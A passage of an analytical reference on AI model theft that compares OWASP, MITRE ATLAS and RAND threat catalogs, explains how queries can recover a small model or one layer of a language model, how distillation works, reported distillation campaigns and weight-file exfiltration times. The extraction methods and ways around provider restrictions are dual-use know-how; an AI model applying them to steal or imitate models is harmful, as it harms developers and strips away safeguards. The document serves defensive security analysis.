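A risk that tops the vote but has no recorded incidents scores 0.75. Prompt injection is close to this case and ranks first because of the vote. OWASP attributes its low incident count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases. Misinformation received few votes but had many incidents, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

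In an invented example, a rare but severe theft with a middling vote of 0.5 and almost no incidents would score about 0.38. A common but milder problem with a vote of only 0.4 and an incident score of 0.9 would score about 0.53 and rank above it. A theft with few recorded incidents gets nearly all of its score from the vote, while more common problems can also gain from their incident scores.

Counting incidents also leaves out severity. The theft of a frontier model's weights from a laboratory would count as one case among thousands, the same as a chatbot running up an unexpected bill. The 2023 machine-learning list at least had a separate rating for impact.

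The choice of databases probably lowers the count for direct theft further, because vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws and an employee who copies a weight file may not exploit one. A low count could mean that thefts are rare, that developers prevent them or that nobody has noticed them. The voters can correct for a low count, as they did with prompt injection, but only if they worry about theft, and people who build on another company's model have no weights of their own to lose.

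The new method cannot explain why Model Theft lost its entry, because that happened in the 2025 edition, when OWASP still relied entirely on votes. The rise of Unbounded Consumption also doesn't show that concern about theft has grown, because the entry has a single rank for several harms. Superblocks, a software vendor, reports that incident data raised the entry above where the vote alone would have placed it, but an increase in attacks that run up companies' cloud bills would have that effect even if nobody had copied a model. Theft is also unlikely to regain its own entry soon. Respan reports that OWASP avoided adding narrow categories in 2026 because it thought they would fragment the list.

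### How the recommended measures changed

OWASP's advice has changed along with its definitions. The table compares the three entries from 2023 to 2025.

| Measure | Machine-learning list, 2023 | LLM list, 2023–24 | LLM list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | In the introduction only | No |
| Central model inventory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring | Use of the model | Access to model repositories | Consumption of resources |
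| Supplier checks | No | Yes | No |
| Physical security | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on the rate of queries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding token probabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Training the model to resist extraction queries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Watermarking | Code and training data | Stages of the model's life cycle | Outputs |
| Legal protection | Yes | No | No |

The shift is clearest in OWASP's advice on monitoring. In the 2023–24 list, OWASP told companies to audit the access logs of their model repositories, where an intruder or a disloyal employee might leave a trace. In 2025 it told them to watch for unusual resource consumption. That would not detect someone who used an administrator's stolen password to copy the model file, because copying a file involves no inference.

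The purpose of watermarking also changed. In the machine-learning list, OWASP recommends watermarking code and training data so that an owner can trace a theft to its source. By 2025, it was recommending watermarks in the model's outputs, to help the owner detect their unauthorized use. Such a watermark could help show that someone had trained a model on the outputs, but only after the imitation model existed.

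The 2025 entry added one measure aimed specifically at extraction. OWASP advises providers to restrict or obscure log-probabilities and logit bias, a setting that lets customers make particular tokens more or less likely. Unlike MITRE's similar advice in ATLAS, this applies to language models. It would make their parameters harder to recover but would not stop distillation.

For 2026, Invicti and Citadelo both report hard spending caps, controls that count tokens as well as requests, and circuit breakers that stop an agent from looping. A cap on tokens per customer would slow an imitator. The circuit breakers would probably have no effect, since half a million separate requests for summaries do not form a loop. A spending cap might not stop the imitator at all if it covers only the company's own costs and the imitator pays for every query.

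### Theft in the AI Exchange

OWASP's AI Exchange separates the types of model theft that the 2025 list merged or left out. In an older version of the guide, OWASP explains that it organizes threats by attack surface (how and where an attack takes place) rather than by impact. It therefore treats theft through use, theft from a live system and theft during development as separate threats. Theft from a live system means taking the parameters from a system in operation, for example by breaking into the network.

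OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists the engineering environment and the supply chain among the places an attacker might strike. Data preparation and model training add new elements to that environment, each of which attackers can target. A company could protect its public service well and still lose the model from a machine its researchers use for experiments.

Under this scheme, a theft using the court-rulings firm's password could fall into either of two categories. It is theft from a live system if the storage server supplies the machines that answer customers, and development-time theft if the server holds the results of training runs. Neither kind depends on how many queries customers send. Different people may be responsible for the two servers, so the distinction helps the firm decide who should act.

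OWASP offered the older version, a draft, as input to other projects, including the EU AI Act, two international standards and both of its own top-ten lists. The 2025 list did not adopt the three-way division, which would have used three of its ten places on what many readers would regard as one risk.

Some cases are hard to classify even in the AI Exchange's scheme. A forgotten backup may belong to neither the live system nor the engineering environment, and an insider may have access to both. Dividing threats by attack surface helps a company decide which systems to protect, but it is less useful for understanding who might steal from them.

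## What querying a model yields, and what copying its weights yields

How much a thief can get by querying a model depends mainly on the model's size and how much its answers reveal. A thief may need only a few dozen queries to recover every parameter of a very small model. Researchers have recovered one layer of large language models this way, but a thief who wants such a model's abilities has to train an imitation. A thief who copies the weight file gets the whole model, whatever its size.

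### Recovering a small model exactly

Early research on query-based theft dealt with models far smaller than today's. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services on which customers could train a model and, in some cases, charge others for its predictions. The simplest models were logistic regressions, which estimate the probability p that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Such a model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds a constant b:

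log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

Here x stands for the inputs, w for the weights, and w · x for the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The thief chooses x and can calculate the left-hand side, the log-odds, from the probability that the service returns. Each query therefore gives the thief one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the weights and the constant), so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

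Suppose the court-rulings firm also sells a model that estimates an appeal's chance of success from two numbers, so that d = 2. The thief then needs three queries.

| Inputs | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The thief now has the firm's exact model and can assess any appeal without paying. If the firm rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the same three queries would give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98, still close enough for most purposes.

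Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to recover logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets. They estimated the cost on Google's platform at less than ten cents. The number of queries did not depend on the amount of training data, so even a model that was expensive to train could be copied for little money.

Neural networks took more work because their equations are not linear. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of the inputs tested. The researchers also tested the defence of returning only the predicted category, without a probability. Their attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on over 99% of inputs.

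The researchers gave three reasons for stealing a model: to avoid query charges, to learn about the training data, and to evade a detector. MITRE's ATLAS entries on inference APIs reflect the same three aims. For a model with 41 parameters, it makes little difference whether the thief queries it or copies its file.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

These methods do not work on large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several obstacles. A customer sends tokens, which cannot be adjusted in tiny steps as numbers can. The models also contain components that the earlier attacks could not handle, their outputs have limited precision, and they are orders of magnitude larger than the models attacked before. But the last step of a language model's calculation is simple enough to analyze.

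After processing the text through many layers, a language model arrives at a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, m. The model multiplies h by a matrix W, the embedding matrix mentioned earlier, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

W has v rows and m columns, where v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Since v is much larger than m, the model produces a long list of scores from a much shorter list of numbers, which leaves a pattern in the scores. The model then converts the scores in z into probabilities for the next token.

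A toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two shows the pattern. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might then give:

| Hidden vector | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| (3, 2) | (3, 2, 5, 4) |

The scores in the bottom row are three times those in the top row plus twice those in the middle row. Every new list of scores will be a weighted sum of the same two lists, however many prompts an attacker sends. The attacker can therefore conclude that the hidden width is two without ever seeing a hidden vector.

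For a real model, the attacker collects n score vectors and makes them the columns of a matrix Z. Then Z = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a mixture of the others. The rank of Z cannot exceed m, and with enough varied prompts it equals m.

Computers round their results, so the mixtures in a real matrix are never exact. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and measures the strength of each:

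Z = UΣVᵀ

The strengths, called singular values, lie on the diagonal of Σ. The first m are large and the rest are close to zero, so the position of the sharp drop reveals the hidden width. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of significant singular values stopped growing at 2,048 even as the researchers sent more queries. They tested six open models, and for five their estimate was within one of the stated width. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768 and concluded that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

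The same decomposition nearly reveals W. The first m columns of UΣ equal WG, where G is an m-by-m matrix that the attacker does not know. Outputs alone cannot settle what G is, because a model with the matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same scores:

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

In the toy model, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would not change the outputs a customer sees. The attacker therefore recovers W only up to a linear transformation. A working copy would also need earlier layers that produce matching hidden vectors, which the attack does not recover.

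### What the attack cost, and what providers changed

The algebra works only if the attacker can see a score for every token, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that provided this. But some APIs returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which was enough to reconstruct all the scores. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested the attack on five of its models.

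| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. To protect the weights, the researchers estimated the cost of recovering W for the three newer models without recovering it. They later deleted the data from the attack. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. They estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden width at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

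OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing logit bias (the setting that adjusts token scores), replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or preventing customers from using it together with log-probabilities. OWASP's 2025 advice to restrict logit bias and log-probabilities addresses the same weakness.

W is a small part of a large model. In a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 8,192, W has 100,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 819 million, which is 0.08% of the model. Even those entries are not fully determined, because the matrix G, with 67 million entries of its own, is unknown. The hidden width is somewhat useful to a competitor because it roughly indicates the model's total size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences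 of learning the layer.

### Attempts to go further

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether an attacker could recover the other 99.92%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond one layer, because the earlier layers are not simple multiplications. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists the parts of language models that researchers had learned to steal by then, including the final layer and the decoding algorithm, the rule for choosing each token from the probabilities. The paper is theoretical and deals with much simpler language models, including a kind that dates to the 1950s.

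Research since then has moved closer to the components of modern models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) is a theoretical study of recovering the weights of attention layers from a model's outputs alone. Attention layers relate the tokens in a text to one another. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (November 2026) concerns an entire transformer block, which combines attention with a further layer of processing. A large language model has many of these blocks in sequence. The aim is to find parameters that make a copy of the block behave identically on every permitted input, even if they differ from the original's.

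The attacker in that work can send any permitted sequence of vectors directly into the block and see the vector that comes out. A customer of an inference API can't do this, because the customer's text passes through every block in turn and the API returns only the final result. To use this method on a complete model, an attacker would need to observe each block separately, and anyone with that much access to a developer's machines might find it easier to copy the weights file.

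Extraction from large language models has therefore been shown only in research, and only for a small part of the model. The Realized label on ATLAS's Extract AI Model entry refers to distillation.

### How distillation works

A distiller starts with a student model, which they may have trained themselves or built from weights that are free to download. They collect prompts that exercise the abilities they want, send them to the target model (the teacher) and save the answers. They then discard the poor answers and train the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

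During training, the student tries to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability q to the token that the teacher actually wrote, and the penalty is −log q. A student that gave the right token a probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3, while one that gave it 0.5 incurs about 0.7. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the answers:

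L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the prompt and yₜ is the teacher's token at position t. The formula does not use the teacher's weights, so the student can have a different size and architecture. It also does not use the teacher's token probabilities, so hiding them does not prevent distillation.

Distillers particularly want the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Gemini models typically summarize their reasoning before users see it, and that attackers have tried to make them reveal the full reasoning.

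A distiller can also use the teacher to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and training favors the attempts that scored well. The student then learns from the teacher's grades without copying its answers.

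Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes theft, in the catalogs' sense, when the original model's owner has not agreed to it.

### Campaigns that companies have disclosed

OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation of its models since early 2025, and in February 2026 it sent a memo about it to a US House committee on competition with China. According to the passages of the memo that Just Security quotes, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from US models for distillation and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. The News reported that neither DeepSeek nor its owner, High-Flyer, immediately answered Reuters' questions about the memo.

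The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the model's internal reasoning. It attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. It saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google also says thieves once had to break into a company to steal its technology, but can now clone some of a model's abilities through the API.

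Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its February disclosure attributed the 16 million exchanges to three laboratories, with MiniMax responsible for most of them. In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). According to Lawfare, that campaign ran from April 22 to June 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added further cases in September.

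| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Included in a total of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, included in the same total |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Included in the same total |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
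| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures cannot simply be added. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day in the campaign that Anthropic described in June, but roughly 850 at the peak of the activity described in September, when more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. A per-account limit that stopped the heavier traffic could have missed all of the lighter traffic.

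Some of the companies also collected Claude's answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company can buy such records without having an account that the provider could ban.

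Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to particular laboratories with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that saw the same activity. In DeepSeek's case, it says it traced accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and used the disclosure to argue for restricting AI chip exports to China.

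The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international brand), and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September that year, many months after R1. This error weakens the advisory as evidence about which models DeepSeek used, though DeepSeek may still have distilled some.

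None of the three laboratories accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a common practice that US companies also use.

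Independent researchers have also questioned the claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 through distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw a lack of evidence for it, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless stated in their September advisory that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

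The volume of traffic is the best-supported part of these accounts, because a provider can count the requests it receives. It is harder to establish who sent them, and harder still to establish what the senders gained.

### How close an imitation comes

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two ways to judge a stolen model, accuracy and fidelity. A copy is accurate if it performs as well as the original on some set of tasks. It has high fidelity if it gives the same output as the original on every input. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if their mistakes fall on different cases. An imitator who wants to compete with the court-rulings firm needs only accuracy, but an attacker who wants to practice on the copy before attacking the original needs fidelity, at least on the inputs used in the attack.

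The copies of small models from 2016 had both. For distilled frontier models, the public evidence is much weaker. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so the campaigns were plausibly worthwhile. But the company does not quantify the gain or compare a specific student model with its teacher, so the finding does not show how much of the gap between them distillation can close.

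The accused companies' results cannot settle the question either. TechInformed noted that the three laboratories named in February all had models in the top 15 of a performance leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. But these laboratories also have their own researchers, data and training methods. To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to train the same student model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. And if a company forwards some requests to Claude, someone testing its service might unknowingly be testing Claude.

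The teacher's refusals also limit what a distiller can collect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distill the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

However, refusals may not keep dangerous abilities out of the student. Anthropic also reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its explanation is that general reasoning ability carries over to many kinds of task. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer, so a student could become more capable without learning to refuse. If this is right, an imitation is closer to a stolen original in its potential for misuse than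 the teacher's refusals would suggest, although Anthropic gives no figures for this effect either.

Providers can try to lower the quality of the imitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google's defences can degrade a student model's performance, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes saved conversations less useful for training. The quality of an imitation therefore depends partly on how early the provider notices the campaign.

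### Copying the file

A copied weight file is identical to the original, so the thief does not have to choose prompts, filter answers or wonder which abilities a student model has missed. Once the thief has reached the file, the practical difficulty is its size.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each parameter occupies two bytes. Transferring it takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second and about 185 days at one megabit per second. Carlini and colleagues note that companies typically store large production models in a compressed form, with only 4 or 8 bits per parameter, which shortens the transfer.

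| Storage per parameter | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |

A developer that tightly restricts outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights can therefore make a theft take months instead of an afternoon, which leaves more time to notice it. If the developer cut off the slowest transfer in the table after 30 days, the thief would have about 16% of the file and could not run the model. Restricting the network does not stop a burglar or an insider who leaves with a drive.

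The same restriction would hardly help against distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 2,000 tokens of about four bytes each, the text would total roughly 128 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the two-terabyte file. It would also leave through the public API, where the provider expects to send large amounts of text. If the provider bans a distiller's accounts halfway through, the distiller can still train on the answers already collected.

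After collecting a model's outputs, a distiller still needs a capable student model and enough computing power to train it. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Someone with the weight file can skip this training, and can also use the copy as a teacher model, with access to every token probability and no limit on queries.

A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic could count the exchanges in the distillation campaigns and see what they targeted because every request passed through its systems. After a thief copies the weights, the developer may have no way of knowing how the thief is using the model, or even that anyone else has it.

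Distillers have one advantage over weight thieves, which is that they can switch to each new model the developer releases. Anthropic found that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A thief who had copied the older model's weights would have had to break in again to get the new ones.

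## Matching the catalogs entry by entry

Of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists, ATLAS covers 20 at least in part, and OWASP's 2023–24 entry on model theft covers 15. Fourteen are covered by neither, and nine of those are physical attacks or part of what RAND calls human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

### The matching rule and the table

A vector has a close match if an entry describes the same method. It has a partial match if an entry covers only some forms of the method, mentions it in passing or describes something much broader. A match depends on the entry's description rather than its name, so ATLAS's Extract AI Model matches distillation. A category has a close match if more than half of its vectors have close matches, and no match if none of its vectors has even a partial match. All other categories have partial matches. A link from ATLAS to ATT&CK does not count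 as a match.

The marks are this reference's own judgments, not RAND's, MITRE's or OWASP's, and another reader might set some of them one step higher or lower. The OWASP column uses the 2023–24 entry because later editions dropped most of that entry's material on direct theft.

| RAND category | ATLAS, release 2026.07 | OWASP, Model Theft, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Partial: Exploit Public-Facing Application | Partial: a vulnerability in the company's infrastructure |
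| Compromising existing credentials | Close: Phishing, Unsecured Credentials, OS Credential Dumping | None |
| Undermining the access control system itself | Partial: Exploitation for Defense Evasion | Partial: the same infrastructure example |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Partial: AI Artifact Collection, Use Alternate Authentication Material | Partial: a misconfigured model repository |
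| AI-specific attack vectors | Close: Extract AI Model, AI Supply Chain Compromise, AI Agent Tool Invocation | Partial: collecting answers to train a copy |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Partial: Steal Web Session Cookie | Partial: a side-channel attack |
| Unauthorized physical access | Partial: Evade AI Model | Partial: a mention of physically stolen models |
| Supply chain attacks | Partial: AI Supply Chain Compromise | Partial: a leak through the supply chain |
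| Human intelligence | None | Partial: a disgruntled employee |

By category, the two catalogs look almost complete, since each misses only one of the nine. Counting vectors gives a different picture.

| RAND category | Vectors | ATLAS: close / partial / none | OWASP: close / partial / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 0 / 3 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 1 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
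| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | 0 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 2 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | 3 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 1 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | 0 / 1 / 6 | 0 / 1 / 6 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 4 |
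| Total | 38 | 7 / 13 / 18 | 2 / 13 / 23 |

Of the 18 vectors that ATLAS lacks, 11 are in the physical and human-intelligence categories. Outside those two categories, ATLAS covers 19 of 26 vectors, so its scope extends beyond query-based attacks. But few of its matches are close, because most of its intrusion entries are general.

Two of the ATLAS marks are generous. One is for evading physical access controls, which is among RAND's seven physical vectors. Under Evade AI Model, MITRE notes that a deepfake can get an attacker into systems that use AI-based biometric authentication, which would include a data center's doors if they used face recognition. The other mark is for eavesdropping, and it rests on MITRE's remark that attackers can take session cookies from network traffic. Without these two marks, ATLAS would cover 18 vectors and have no match in three categories.

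### Stolen passwords, software flaws and forged access

ATLAS matches RAND best on stolen credentials. Phishing and Impersonation match RAND's social engineering, Unsecured Credentials matches its exposed credentials, and OS Credential Dumping matches its expansion of illegitimate access. ATLAS lacks RAND's vector for guessing or cracking passwords. RAND reports that 6% of passwords are among the 1,000 most common and 54% are among the ten million most common, so a program that tries them in order will often succeed. OWASP recommends strong authentication but does not describe an attack on credentials.

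RAND divides software flaws by how much is known about them. Some have a patch that the victim has not installed, some are public but not fully patched, and some are zero-days, which the vendor has not yet discovered. ATLAS's Exploit Public-Facing Application would cover an attack through any of these if the program faces the internet. ATLAS has no equivalent of RAND's fourth vector, direct access to zero-days at scale. RAND lists it separately because monitoring software and layered defences that can stop an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with 50. ATLAS describes methods, and the method is the same however many zero-days the attacker has.

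RAND's examples of undermining access control include the SolarWinds intruders, who forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud, and Crypto AG, a company that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned and used to sell weakened encryption devices. ATLAS covers the use of stolen tokens and the exploitation of flaws in security software, but not forging tokens or building a weakness into an encryption product. OWASP's coverage here may be thin because another of its lists covers access control. RAND points out that weak access control was the most frequent category in OWASP's general list for web applications, the OWASP Top 10.

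Among the AI-specific vectors, ATLAS has close matches for distillation, deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, and prompt-triggered code execution, in which text sent to a model leads a connected program to run an attacker's commands. An ATLAS case study of prompt-triggered code execution covers MathGPT, a website that used GPT-3 to turn math questions into Python code and then ran the code. According to MITRE, in January 2023 a tester wrote prompts that produced code he chose and obtained the site's GPT-3 API key. He could have used up the site's query budget, but the key gave him no access to GPT-3's weights.

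Extraction is only a partial match, since it falls under the general wording of Exfiltration via AI Inference API but has no entry of its own.

OWASP's entry touches on four vectors that ATLAS lacks: side-channel attacks, physical theft, leaks through suppliers, and an employee's cooperation.

### What ATLAS leaves to ATT&CK

Some of the 18 unmatched vectors are missing from ATLAS because MITRE covers them in its older framework, ATT&CK, which has long had techniques for at least four of them. Brute Force covers guessing and cracking passwords, and Hardware Additions covers devices that an attacker connects to a victim's machines. Replication Through Removable Media covers malicious software spread on removable media, which can reach a network with no outside connection. Trusted Relationship covers entry through a supplier's access. A security team that uses both frameworks therefore has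 fewer gaps than the table suggests, but it has to work out for itself which ATT&CK techniques lead to the weights.

MITRE has also been adding AI material to ATT&CK. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with member companies, describes techniques in which attackers use AI to research their targets, invent pretexts and write phishing lures. In these techniques AI is the attacker's tool, and the victim need not be an AI developer but could be a hospital or a bank. A thief could use the same tools to deceive an engineer at an AI developer, but the techniques do not cover how the thief would then use the engineer's access.

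MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on October 13, 2026, adding what the release notes call "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks. The release summary highlights attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but doesn't mention model theft. "AI-focused" could mean attacks on AI systems, so one of the new techniques may apply to model theft, but the summary doesn't show that one does.

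### Bribery, extortion, planted candidates and armed entry

The claim that ATLAS and OWASP neglect theft by people is hardest to support for these four vectors, because a loosely related entry could still cover them.

ATLAS has no entry for bribery. The closest entries are Phishing and Impersonation, but both depend on deception, and an employee who takes a bribe knows what the money is for. If the employee sold a password, Valid Accounts would cover the buyer's later use of it but not the bribe.

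ATLAS comes closest to describing extortion in its Financial Harm entry, which includes losses caused by pressure to hand over money. The harm in that entry is the payment itself. ATLAS does not describe pressure used to gain access, such as blackmailing an engineer to get at the weights.

A planted candidate is someone who gets hired in order to steal. Such a person might need a false identity, and ATLAS covers several ways to create one. In one case study, a man got past identity checks run by the company ID.me by wearing the same wigs in his selfies as in the photos on his forged driver's licenses. He then used the verified accounts to claim unemployment benefits. A spy could use similar methods to pass a background check, but ATLAS has no technique for getting a job as a way into a company.

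ATLAS lists nothing like armed entry. Its physical techniques concern what a system's sensors pick up, and the equipment it lists includes stickers, disguises and laser pointers. RAND's catalog even includes a military takeover.

OWASP's Model Theft entry partly covers one of the four vectors, RAND's "bribes and cooperation". It includes cooperation by a disgruntled employee but not bribery. It does not cover extortion, planted candidates or armed entry.

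ATT&CK might narrow the gap slightly. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that version 19 added a Social Engineering technique, which covers manipulation through any communication channel. A blackmail message could arguably qualify. However, the technique's two sub-techniques, Impersonation and Email Spoofing, both involve deception, so an open offer of money would not fit well.

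### Attacks with no RAND vector

Conversely, many attacks central to ATLAS and the OWASP lists have no counterpart in RAND's catalog.

| Attack | ATLAS entry | OWASP's 2023–24 list | RAND vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input so that a model misjudges it (evasion) | Evade AI Model | No entry of its own | None |
| Corrupting training data (poisoning) | Training Data Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | None |
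| Finding out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | Infer Training Data Membership | No entry of its own | None |
| Overloading a model | Denial of AI Service | Model Denial of Service | None |
| Making a model disobey its operator (prompt injection) | LLM Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Only if it leads to code execution |
| Tampering with AI software or models before the victim installs them | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Intentional ML supply chain compromise |

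RAND left out vectors it considered "less likely to be part of a weight-theft attack chain", for example training data poisoning and prompt injection unrelated to code execution. It does not name evasion or membership inference there, but both fall outside its scope. Evasion makes a model give wrong answers, and RAND excludes attacks on a model's integrity. Membership inference reveals training data, and RAND also excludes attacks on the confidentiality of that data.

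The exclusion makes sense for most of these attacks. A thief gains nothing by making a face-recognition system misidentify someone, unless the system controls a door. MITRE mentions one other plausible use of evasion, which is getting malware past an AI-based detector during an ordinary intrusion. In RAND's scheme, that intrusion would still count under another vector, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw.

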